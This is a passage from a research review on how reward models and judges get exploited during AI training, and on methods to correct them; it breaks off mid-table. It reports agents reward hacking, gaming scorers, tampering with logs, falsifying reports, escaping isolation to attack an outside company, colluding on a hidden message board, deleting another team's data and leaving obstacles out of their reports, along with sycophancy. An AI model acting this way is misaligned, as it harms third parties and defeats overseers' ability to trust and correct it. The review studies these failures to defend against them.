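The same idea leads to a way of predicting which of a judge's errors matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that decide whether an answer to a math problem matches the correct one. Most of these judges sometimes accept content-free answers, which contain no mathematics at all. The paper sorts these answers into 14 patterns and measures the exposure of each one, meaning the number of rewarded responses it can expect per training step:

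$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses in a step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it.

Take a step of 256 responses. Suppose the policy produces a common pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. It earns about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A rare pattern that the policy produces 0.5% of the time, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns only about 1.2. We should expect the policy to exploit the common pattern first, even though the judge is much better at catching it. (The acceptance rates come from the paper, and the production rates are invented.)

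Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They recorded each pattern's exposure before the runs. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in 6 of those 12 runs, and the production rate alone did so in 2.

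Six further runs tested whether exposure predicts better than the false-acceptance rate or the production rate. Each policy had learned just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of those rates gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

Exposure also helps explain why accuracy on a fixed test can mislead. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%) but was more likely to accept some content-free answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Testing directly for false acceptances is much more useful than measuring overall accuracy. Across the core runs, the false-acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.937, not far below the 0.974 for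 exposure.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO measures each reward against the others in its group. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted response gets a push of 2.5 when the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, and 0.5 when it accepts six. A content-free answer may be the only response in the group that earns a reward on a hard problem, while on easy problems many correct answers earn the same reward. Early in training, an accepted content-free answer got about 2.6 times as large a push on hard problems as on easy ones.

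This probably matters for agents with demanding targets. In Li and colleagues' clinical trial, no honest run could reach the target. If a reward model approved only runs that reached it, training would reinforce only falsified records. A target that honest agents can usually reach should be less risky, though none of these experiments tested that with harmful actions.

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not always which one lasts. In four of the two-pattern runs, the judge was more likely to accept the pattern that lost at first, and in three of those runs that pattern had taken over by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the policy gains only from something the judge accepts even more often. In the example above, the rare pattern could still take over eventually if the policy kept producing it.

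The evidence is limited to one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and runs of 300 steps. The untrained policy produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues taught it to produce them by adding examples to its fine-tuning data. The patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. The method gives exposure scores only to listed patterns, so a harmful shortcut that nobody listed would have no score. All of the patterns tested are useless answers that harm no one.

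### Rubric judges

Judges of open-ended writing usually have several biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. The policy's reward was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature: particular words, a particular layout, a blessing, or self-praise. They used the ordinary score alone to measure quality.

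The experiments tested all four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to exploit the bonus for blessings in the instruction task or the one for layout in the health task, perhaps because it rarely produced those features there, which would fit the exposure results.

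The damage also appeared in the policy's results on HealthBench, the benchmark that supplied the health questions for training. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The benchmark measured the quality of the answers, not harm to anyone, although poor health advice can hurt people.

The policy exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, the feature appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. In one setting this happened by step 68. The policy took more than 450 steps to exploit features that appeared mostly in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature that accompanies good work, so the policy produces it more often. Training could likewise reinforce disabling the rest-break check if the warehouse agent tends to do so in runs that otherwise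 go well. This is a guess from six training runs with artificial bonuses.

### Step-by-step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics using only scores from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. They tried two such reward models and got bad results with both, although rating each step might be expected to make a reward model harder to exploit.

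With a Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never got above 3% to 4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and the rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the improvement.

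With a Qwen model, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This reward model is designed to detect the first wrong step, and it scores a solution by its worst step, so a sentence with no mathematics can score highly because it contains no wrong step.

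The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it produced few correct solutions to reinforce and had little accuracy to lose. A stronger policy might do better with the same reward models. Even so, the second run shows a risk in only penalizing mistakes. A warehouse reward model that took points off for unsafe steps and gave none for shipping orders would teach the agent to do nothing. The drivers would be safe, but the owner would soon replace the reward model because no orders would ship.

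### Errors that spread to new cases

A policy can also learn a judge's errors and apply them to cases the judge never scored. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. Policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

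The 750 training questions included some about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answered twelve of these correctly, but one judge, at its strictest setting, rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals of former countries that it had previously gotten right, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the former countries' capitals right, so training had not erased the information.

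To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. In one version of this test, with a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve answers had been rewarded and 90% when none had. A developer who watched only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have missed the change. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five were uncertain about the same thing.

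When a judge's error concerned only a single answer, however, the policy memorised that wrong answer for its question, but almost nothing carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance checked this with a grader that accepted wrong answers in no pattern. After training, the grader accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions and about 35% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

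These policies became too cautious about correct answers, which is the reverse of false acceptance. Still, the experiment suggests checking whether the errors of a reward model that scores actions are isolated or consistent. An agent may learn little from one wrongly accepted case of a disabled safety check, but if the reward model accepts disabled checks whenever punctuality improves, the agent could learn that as a rule and apply it to equipment it never saw in training. Yue and Vance found that rewarded habits can spread in this way, since graders that favored long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Whether a tolerance for harmful actions would spread as easily is untested.

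## Evidence from released and internally deployed systems

Anyone can watch what a released AI system does, but developers seldom publish the scores that a reward model gave similar behavior in training. If a commercial agent disabled a warehouse's rest-break check, we could not tell why. Its reward model may have scored such actions highly, its reward may have come from a program that counted on-time orders rather than from a learned model, or it may never have encountered a rest-break check in training. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns policies, though developers occasionally reveal something about the reward.

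### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

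OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

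Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to quit a job. The primary signal scores a balanced reply 1.0 and an enthusiastic one 0.6, while the user-rating signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal / user ratings | Balanced reply | Enthusiastic reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The primary reward model ranks the balanced reply higher in both rows, but in the second row training would favor the enthusiastic one. A developer who tested only the primary reward model would find nothing wrong with it. So even if one reward model rejects a harmful action, training can still favor that action when other rewards outweigh that model's score.

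OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give scores or weights, or say whether the new signal was a trained model. The signal probably was one, because the policy writes new answers during training that no user has rated, and something has to predict how users would rate them.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard behavioral tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favorable user data.

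In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might help when the person giving the thumbs-up is also the person at risk, as with ChatGPT users and in the experiments with exploitable users. Somebody who quits a job on a chatbot's advice, for example, may regret it a month later. It would help less in a case like the warehouse, where the owner can stay satisfied for years while the drivers go without sleep.

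### Hackable environments at Anthropic

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers examined what happens when a policy learns to cheat during training. They taught a pretrained model about reward hacks, in one version by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. In these environments, the model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending a program with a success code before the tests had run.

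The effects spread well beyond coding. Misalignment rose on all six of the study's evaluations at about the point when successful hacks passed 2% of training episodes. The model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code. After the researchers applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

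Tests supplied the reward for these hacks, so their success isn't evidence about learned scores. The researchers also tried penalising hacks with either a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) or a classifier built to detect hacks. Both reduced the wider misalignment to the extent that they reduced the hacking. To reduce hacking, the preference model must have scored many hacks far enough below honest attempts to offset the reward those hacks gained from the tests.

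This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's reward model can reject actions that raise the stated metric. However, a program that exits before its tests run is also useless code, and a preference model could give it a low score for that reason alone, regardless of honesty or harm. Disabling the rest-break check isn't useless, because the orders do ship on time.

In another remedy, inoculation prompting, developers leave the reward unchanged but tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model in the study kept hacking, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Rewarding forbidden hacks probably reinforces rule-breaking in general, and permitting the hacks mostly limits that reinforcement to the hacks themselves.

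In the warehouse example, an inoculation prompt that allowed the agent to tamper with the rest-break check during training might keep that habit from spreading to falsifying the accounts. But the agent would still learn to disable the check, and the reward model would still score B above A.

Qi, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. According to *CheatBench*, they trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments, and the agents went on to attack third-party systems in simulated evaluations to obtain higher rewards. These attacks resemble the warehouse case more than a faked test result does, because the victim has no part in the task. But the finding is still about what the policy learned to do, and a reward model given the records of those attacks might have scored them very low.

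In a different case at Anthropic, a learned score probably was at fault. *CheatBench* also recounts that the company rolled back a training run after agents learned to game an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Honesty is hard to check with a simple program, so a judge or another trained model most likely gave that reward. That model seems to have treated disclaimers as a sign of honesty, much as some reward models treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety. The same agents had begun to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned.

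### Acting on beliefs about the grader

An agent that writes to unseen reviewers appears to be acting on an expectation of how they will grade it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked together to measure how much such expectations matter. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model returned 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

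Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite messages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, and a developer that wants the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce $f$:

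$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

If the first copy used the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model influenced by neither party would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Using two copies helps rule out the simpler explanation that the documents just made the feature more familiar.

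The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Successive checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. The researchers also checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one coding feature averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

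Two further tests concerned honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In the other, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The documents described either a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task at all costs. Which grader they described made little difference for an early checkpoint but a large difference for a late one.

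Falsifying a regulatory report to avoid a penalty is very similar to the violations that Li and colleagues recorded. But the documents determined what the model believed about the grader, and no reward model scored the reports. The experiment therefore suggests that a reward model's errors could spread to new cases in another way besides the one Yue and Vance found, because the policy may act on what it expects its graders to accept. A policy that expects its graders to penalise harm could also behave well in every test while its actual reward model accepts harm. The o3 run left out safety training, so the released model may have been less reward-seeking than these checkpoints.

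### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research (METR, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

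The agents aimed much of their joint work at the benchmark's automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs.

The agents did real harm to an outside company while pursuing a score, but nothing in this account implies that the score came from a learned reward model. METR describes an automated benchmark scorer, which can be an ordinary program. OpenAI was also running the agents with reduced safeguards, so the attack isn't representative of how its released products behave.

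Training may still have contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. The report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A program that checked only whether a task was complete could have given those rewards. Before the report came out, the software developer Simon Willison suggested in *My comment on Now we have a timeline* (2026) that the incident happened during training with verifiable rewards, which a program can check automatically.

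If that is right, the missing safeguard was any score that accounted for the harm. A good reward model reading the agents' messages might have given the attack a very low score. The incident shows how far agents may go to raise a score and is a good source of test cases, but it does not show that a reward model rated the attack highly.

### How often current agents cheat

Two projects published cheating rates for current models in the second half of 2026. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as Fakti.bg reported when the tracker came out in December.

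*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

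That example matches the warehouse case almost exactly, because the deletion actually freed the space but harmed people outside the task. If a researcher could confirm from the record that the file was in use, they could pair this run with one in which the agent left the file alone and freed less space, and have a reward model score both.

*CheatBench* uses harder assignments and plants a clue to a way of cheating. In one task, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't. The overall rate is an average of ten categories. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views, so the overall rate is not strictly a share of runs.

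| Model | Gray Swan | *CheatBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.5% at most | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, is an upper bound because Gray Swan (2026) announced only that several models, including this one, had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. The same models cheat a lot on both tests, but GPT-6 Astra's rate differs greatly between them. Small differences between models on either test may also mean little. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

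Rates vary just as much within *CheatBench*. GPT-6 Astra never cheated when drawing competition entries or repairing software, but it always cheated on tedious calculations it was supposed to do without code. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of zero in five categories and 62% in mathematical research. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects the rate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced the rate substantially, though reminding Gemini 3.8 Flash to submit its own work raised its rate.

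### Why a low rate doesn't show that the reward model rejects harm

Neither test involves the reward model. A policy can have a low cheating rate because a reward model penalised cheating, but there are other possible causes. Earlier training may have made cheating so rare that the reward model hardly ever scored it. A separate classifier may have removed the cheating runs from the training data, or the system prompt may forbid the usual shortcuts.

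Best-of-n sampling could also raise a low cheating rate. If a policy cheated in 0.8% of runs and the reward model scored every cheating run above every honest one, best-of-100 would select a cheating run about 55% of the time. This is the worst case, but a developer could not detect it from the policy's own cheating rate. Training the policy further against that reward model could also make it much less safe.

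A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. That is a reason for caution about the 0.8%, although *CheatBench* found no less cheating in runs where agents said they suspected a test of their honesty. That comparison would miss agents that suspected a test but didn't mention it.

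OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This could be a bigger problem for reward models than the cheating rate, because one that relies on the agent's report can't penalise what the report leaves out.

High cheating rates are just as hard to trace to a reward model. In a protein-design task from *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened the file. A model that can write this might well have given the run a low score if asked to judge it, as most of the agents in Li and colleagues' study did when they scored their own violations.

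## Methods that change what the reward model scores

Developers can try to correct a reward model that scores harmful actions too highly. Some methods retrain the model on its own mistakes, one edits its scoring layer, and others subtract a penalty from the score while the policy trains. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on poor answers, such as padded or formulaic ones. Two older projects used games in which harm could raise the score, and one recent method, RUBAS, trained agents that could do harm with software tools. In all three cases, researchers measured what the agents did, but not whether a learned score ranked a harmful action below a safe one.

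### Retraining on the reward model's own mistakes

Adversarial training searches for outputs that a reward model overrates, then trains the model to score them lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a version called Adv-RM that needs no human labels. It works in rounds:

1. A language model, the attacker, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that one reward model (the target) likes and a second one dislikes. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward.
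2. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Human judges confirmed that it had previously fooled a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model in all the sampled cases, and Nemotron models with 70 and 340 billion parameters in 83% and 79% of cases. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

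Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, further evidence that a fixed test can fail to detect a large change in how well a reward model performs when policies are trained against it.

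These were all poor answers, and Adv-RM would probably miss a harmful action that both reward models score highly. Take $\lambda = 10$, in the range the paper used, and suppose both models score action B (the disabled rest-break check) at 1.3. The attacker's reward for proposing it would be $1.3 - 13 = -11.7$. Its reward for a report full of gibberish that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 would be 20.5, so it will write gibberish instead. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that every reward model overrates, and reward models trained on the same labelers' choices may well all reward punctuality.

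The automatic labels are also a risk. Disagreement between the two models correlated strongly with quality among the attacker's answers (−0.70), but almost not at all among ordinary answers (−0.05). If only one of the two models gave a high score to a clever and safe schedule, Adv-RM could label that schedule as the worse option without anybody checking it.

Process reward models can go through similar training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a generator to introduce errors into correct steps of mathematical solutions. The generator receives 1 if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for each correct judgment and −1 for each incorrect one. Half of the solution steps it trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions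 of the generator, so that it keeps detecting the kinds of errors that earlier versions produced.

The resulting reward model guided other language models as they solved problems. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 89.4%, against 84.3% for the best rival method. Accuracy did not improve on problems like those in training (91.4% against 91.6%). The researchers tested only mathematics and science, and drew at most five candidates for each step, which puts light pressure on the reward model compared with reinforcement learning. They prove that the game between the two models has an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but they don't claim that training reaches it. Even at equilibrium, the reward model could make mistakes.

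This design suits harmful actions better than Adv-RM does, because it doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models. A generator could take a safe step, such as rearranging the loading schedule, and rewrite it so that it also covertly disables the rest-break check. But the method needs a way to verify that the new step is harmful. Juneja and colleagues did this by automatically comparing names, numbers and the order of operations with a reference solution. A simulated warehouse can log whether the rest-break check is on, but no reference solution lists every other way a step could hurt a driver.

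### Editing the scoring layer

Retraining is slow, and a developer may have to repeat it for each new fault. HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on RewardHackBench, changes only the last layer of an existing reward model. This layer computes the score from the model's internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, by giving each number a weight and adding up the results:

$$r = w \cdot h$$

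HARVE first picks the three or four types of fault that the reward model handles worst. For each type it takes the training pairs in which the model preferred the faulty answer, subtracts the internal state for the sound answer from the state for the faulty one, and averages the differences. The result is a direction, a pattern in the internal state that goes with successful deception. The method then removes the part of $w$ that rewards these patterns:

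$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that picks out the part of $w$ lying along the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose an internal state has just two numbers, one for confident tone and one for correct law, with weights of 2 and 1. If the direction points exactly along tone, an $\alpha$ of 1 changes the weights to 0 and 1, and tone no longer affects the score. An $\alpha$ of 1.25 changes them to −0.5 and 1, so a confident tone lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ values from 1.1 to 2.5 for their eight reward models, so every edit reversed the preference rather than just removing it.

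On the targeted faults, the share of pairs in which the models scored the sound answer higher rose by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other faults, the paper's text reports an improvement in all eight models, but its table shows a rise in five and a fall of 0.4 to 1.9 points in three. The researchers did not train or select a policy with the edited models, so we don't know whether the gains would hold when a policy is optimised against them.

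HARVE would be awkward to apply to the choice between A and B. The two records differ in both punctuality and harm, so the direction from A to B would contain both. Removing that direction could also remove the credit a safe agent earns for being punctual by finding a second loading dock. A pair with equal punctuality would isolate the harm, but the reward model in the four-cell example already ranks both such pairs correctly, and HARVE learns only from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The model's fault is that its penalty for harm shrinks when the metric is high, which HARVE isn't designed to repair.

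### Penalties that follow the policy

HARVE and adversarial training finish before the policy starts to train. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead correct the score while training runs. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores, and looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller judge checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

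$$r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties the response triggers})$$

The method, Dynalize, drops a penalty once the sampled responses stop triggering it.

The method was tested on counselling conversations and short stories. In both tasks, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, while results on an outside benchmark rose and then fell.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, late in training | Stories, best | Stories, late in training |
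|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the discovered habits to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring reply without the habits beat one that had them, added these to the 30,000 original examples, and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on the new model also hacked it, mostly in different ways. The two reward models had almost the same test accuracy (78.5% and 78.6%), so the test did not reveal the new model's weaknesses. This makes Adv-RM's result after two rounds less reassuring, because other attacks may still succeed after one stops working.

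If the large model flagged the disabled rest-break check as a bad habit, a penalty of 0.5 would lower B from 1.3 to 0.8, and A would win with 1.0. A harmful action with a lead of more than 0.5 would still win. The method is also likely to miss rare harm, because it accepts a new penalty only with evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts in the sample. If the agent disables the check in 10% of runs, about 84% of samples meet that condition, assuming that runs are independent and the model recognises every case. If the agent disables it in one run in a thousand, only about one sample in 2,000 does. The method could therefore stop a harmful habit from spreading, but it would seldom catch the first few cases, which would put tired drivers on the road if the agent ran a real warehouse rather than a simulator.

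### Scoring harm separately

All these corrections still combine harm and usefulness in one score, so usefulness can offset harm. Some researchers have instead scored harm separately, at first in games. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labeled the morally significant actions in 25 text adventure games, some of which reward the player for acts such as theft. They gave an agent an "artificial conscience", a classifier trained on everyday moral judgments that evaluated each possible action. If it classified an action as wrong, the agent subtracted a large fixed amount from its estimate of the action's value. The agent behaved less harmfully and made about as much progress.

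MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), extended the idea to 134 story games with labels for harms such as deception and power-seeking. Agents trained to collect the games' achievements tended to behave more harmfully. Adding a conscience of the same kind, or a prompt asking the agents to behave morally, reduced the harm but also lowered their achievements somewhat. In both projects, as in the warehouse case, harm can raise a stated metric, but here the games supplied the metric and the researchers measured the agents' behavior.

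*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a separate harm score to chatbots. Labelers compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. The safe and unsafe marks fix the zero point, so that a positive cost means unsafe. A cost therefore has a meaning on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. Training then solves

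$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$$

In practice the algorithm maximises $R - \lambda C$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above zero and lowering it when the average is below zero. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses on the paper's test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. The test covered only written answers.

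Another invented case shows the effect of scoring benefit and harm separately. A safe action has a benefit of 1.0 and no harm, while a harmful action has a benefit of 3.0 and a harm of 1.5. The table adds a version of the harmful action with a larger benefit, and another safe action, the second loading dock, which the cost model mistakenly assigns a harm of 1.1.

| Action | Benefit | Harm score | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 2 |
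|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful action | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful action, larger benefit | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Second loading dock | 3.0 | 1.1 (mistaken) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

With a weight of 1, the harmful action scores higher than the safe one. With a weight of 2, it scores lower, but a benefit of 5.0 makes it score higher again. For any fixed weight, a large enough benefit has the same effect. This is a serious weakness in an agent with a demanding target, because the most harmful shortcut may also bring the largest benefit.

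A limit on harm, by contrast, applies however large the benefit is. If the developer rules out every action with a harm score above 1.2, the harmful action is ruled out whether its benefit is 3.0, 5.0 or 500.

*Safe RLHF*, however, limits only the average harm, so some harmful actions can get through. If the harmful action has a harm of 1.5 and the safe one has none, an agent that maximizes benefit under an average limit of 0.5 will take the harmful action in a third of its runs. Rare disasters fit under the limit even more easily, since an accident with a harm of 100 in one run out of a thousand adds only 0.1 to the average. Safe responses with negative costs can also offset harmful ones. If safe responses have a cost of −1 and harmful ones a cost of 4, the average stays at or below zero as long as no more than one response in five is harmful.

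Limiting the harm score for each action, or for the worst fraction of runs, would address this problem, but only if the cost model detects the harm. If a misleading report hides the harm, the score may be close to zero, and changing the weight or the limit will not help.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the warehouse case because it scores full records of agents using tools. It grades each record on whether the agent chose safe tools, passed them safe inputs, gave a safe final response, and was helpful. GPT-5.1 writes specific criteria for each task in advance, such as a tool that the agent must not call. Programs check all of these criteria except refusals, which a judge identifies. Each of the four measures gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average.

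The weights depend on whether the developers classed the task as harmful, sensitive or benign. The table shows the paper's weights and the rewards for two invented runs. The harmful run scores −1 for misusing a tool and a perfect 1 on the other three counts. The safe run is perfect on safety but scores 0 on helpfulness because it meets only half of the helpfulness criteria.

| Task class | Tools | Inputs | Response | Helpfulness | Reward, harmful run | Reward, safe run |
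|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
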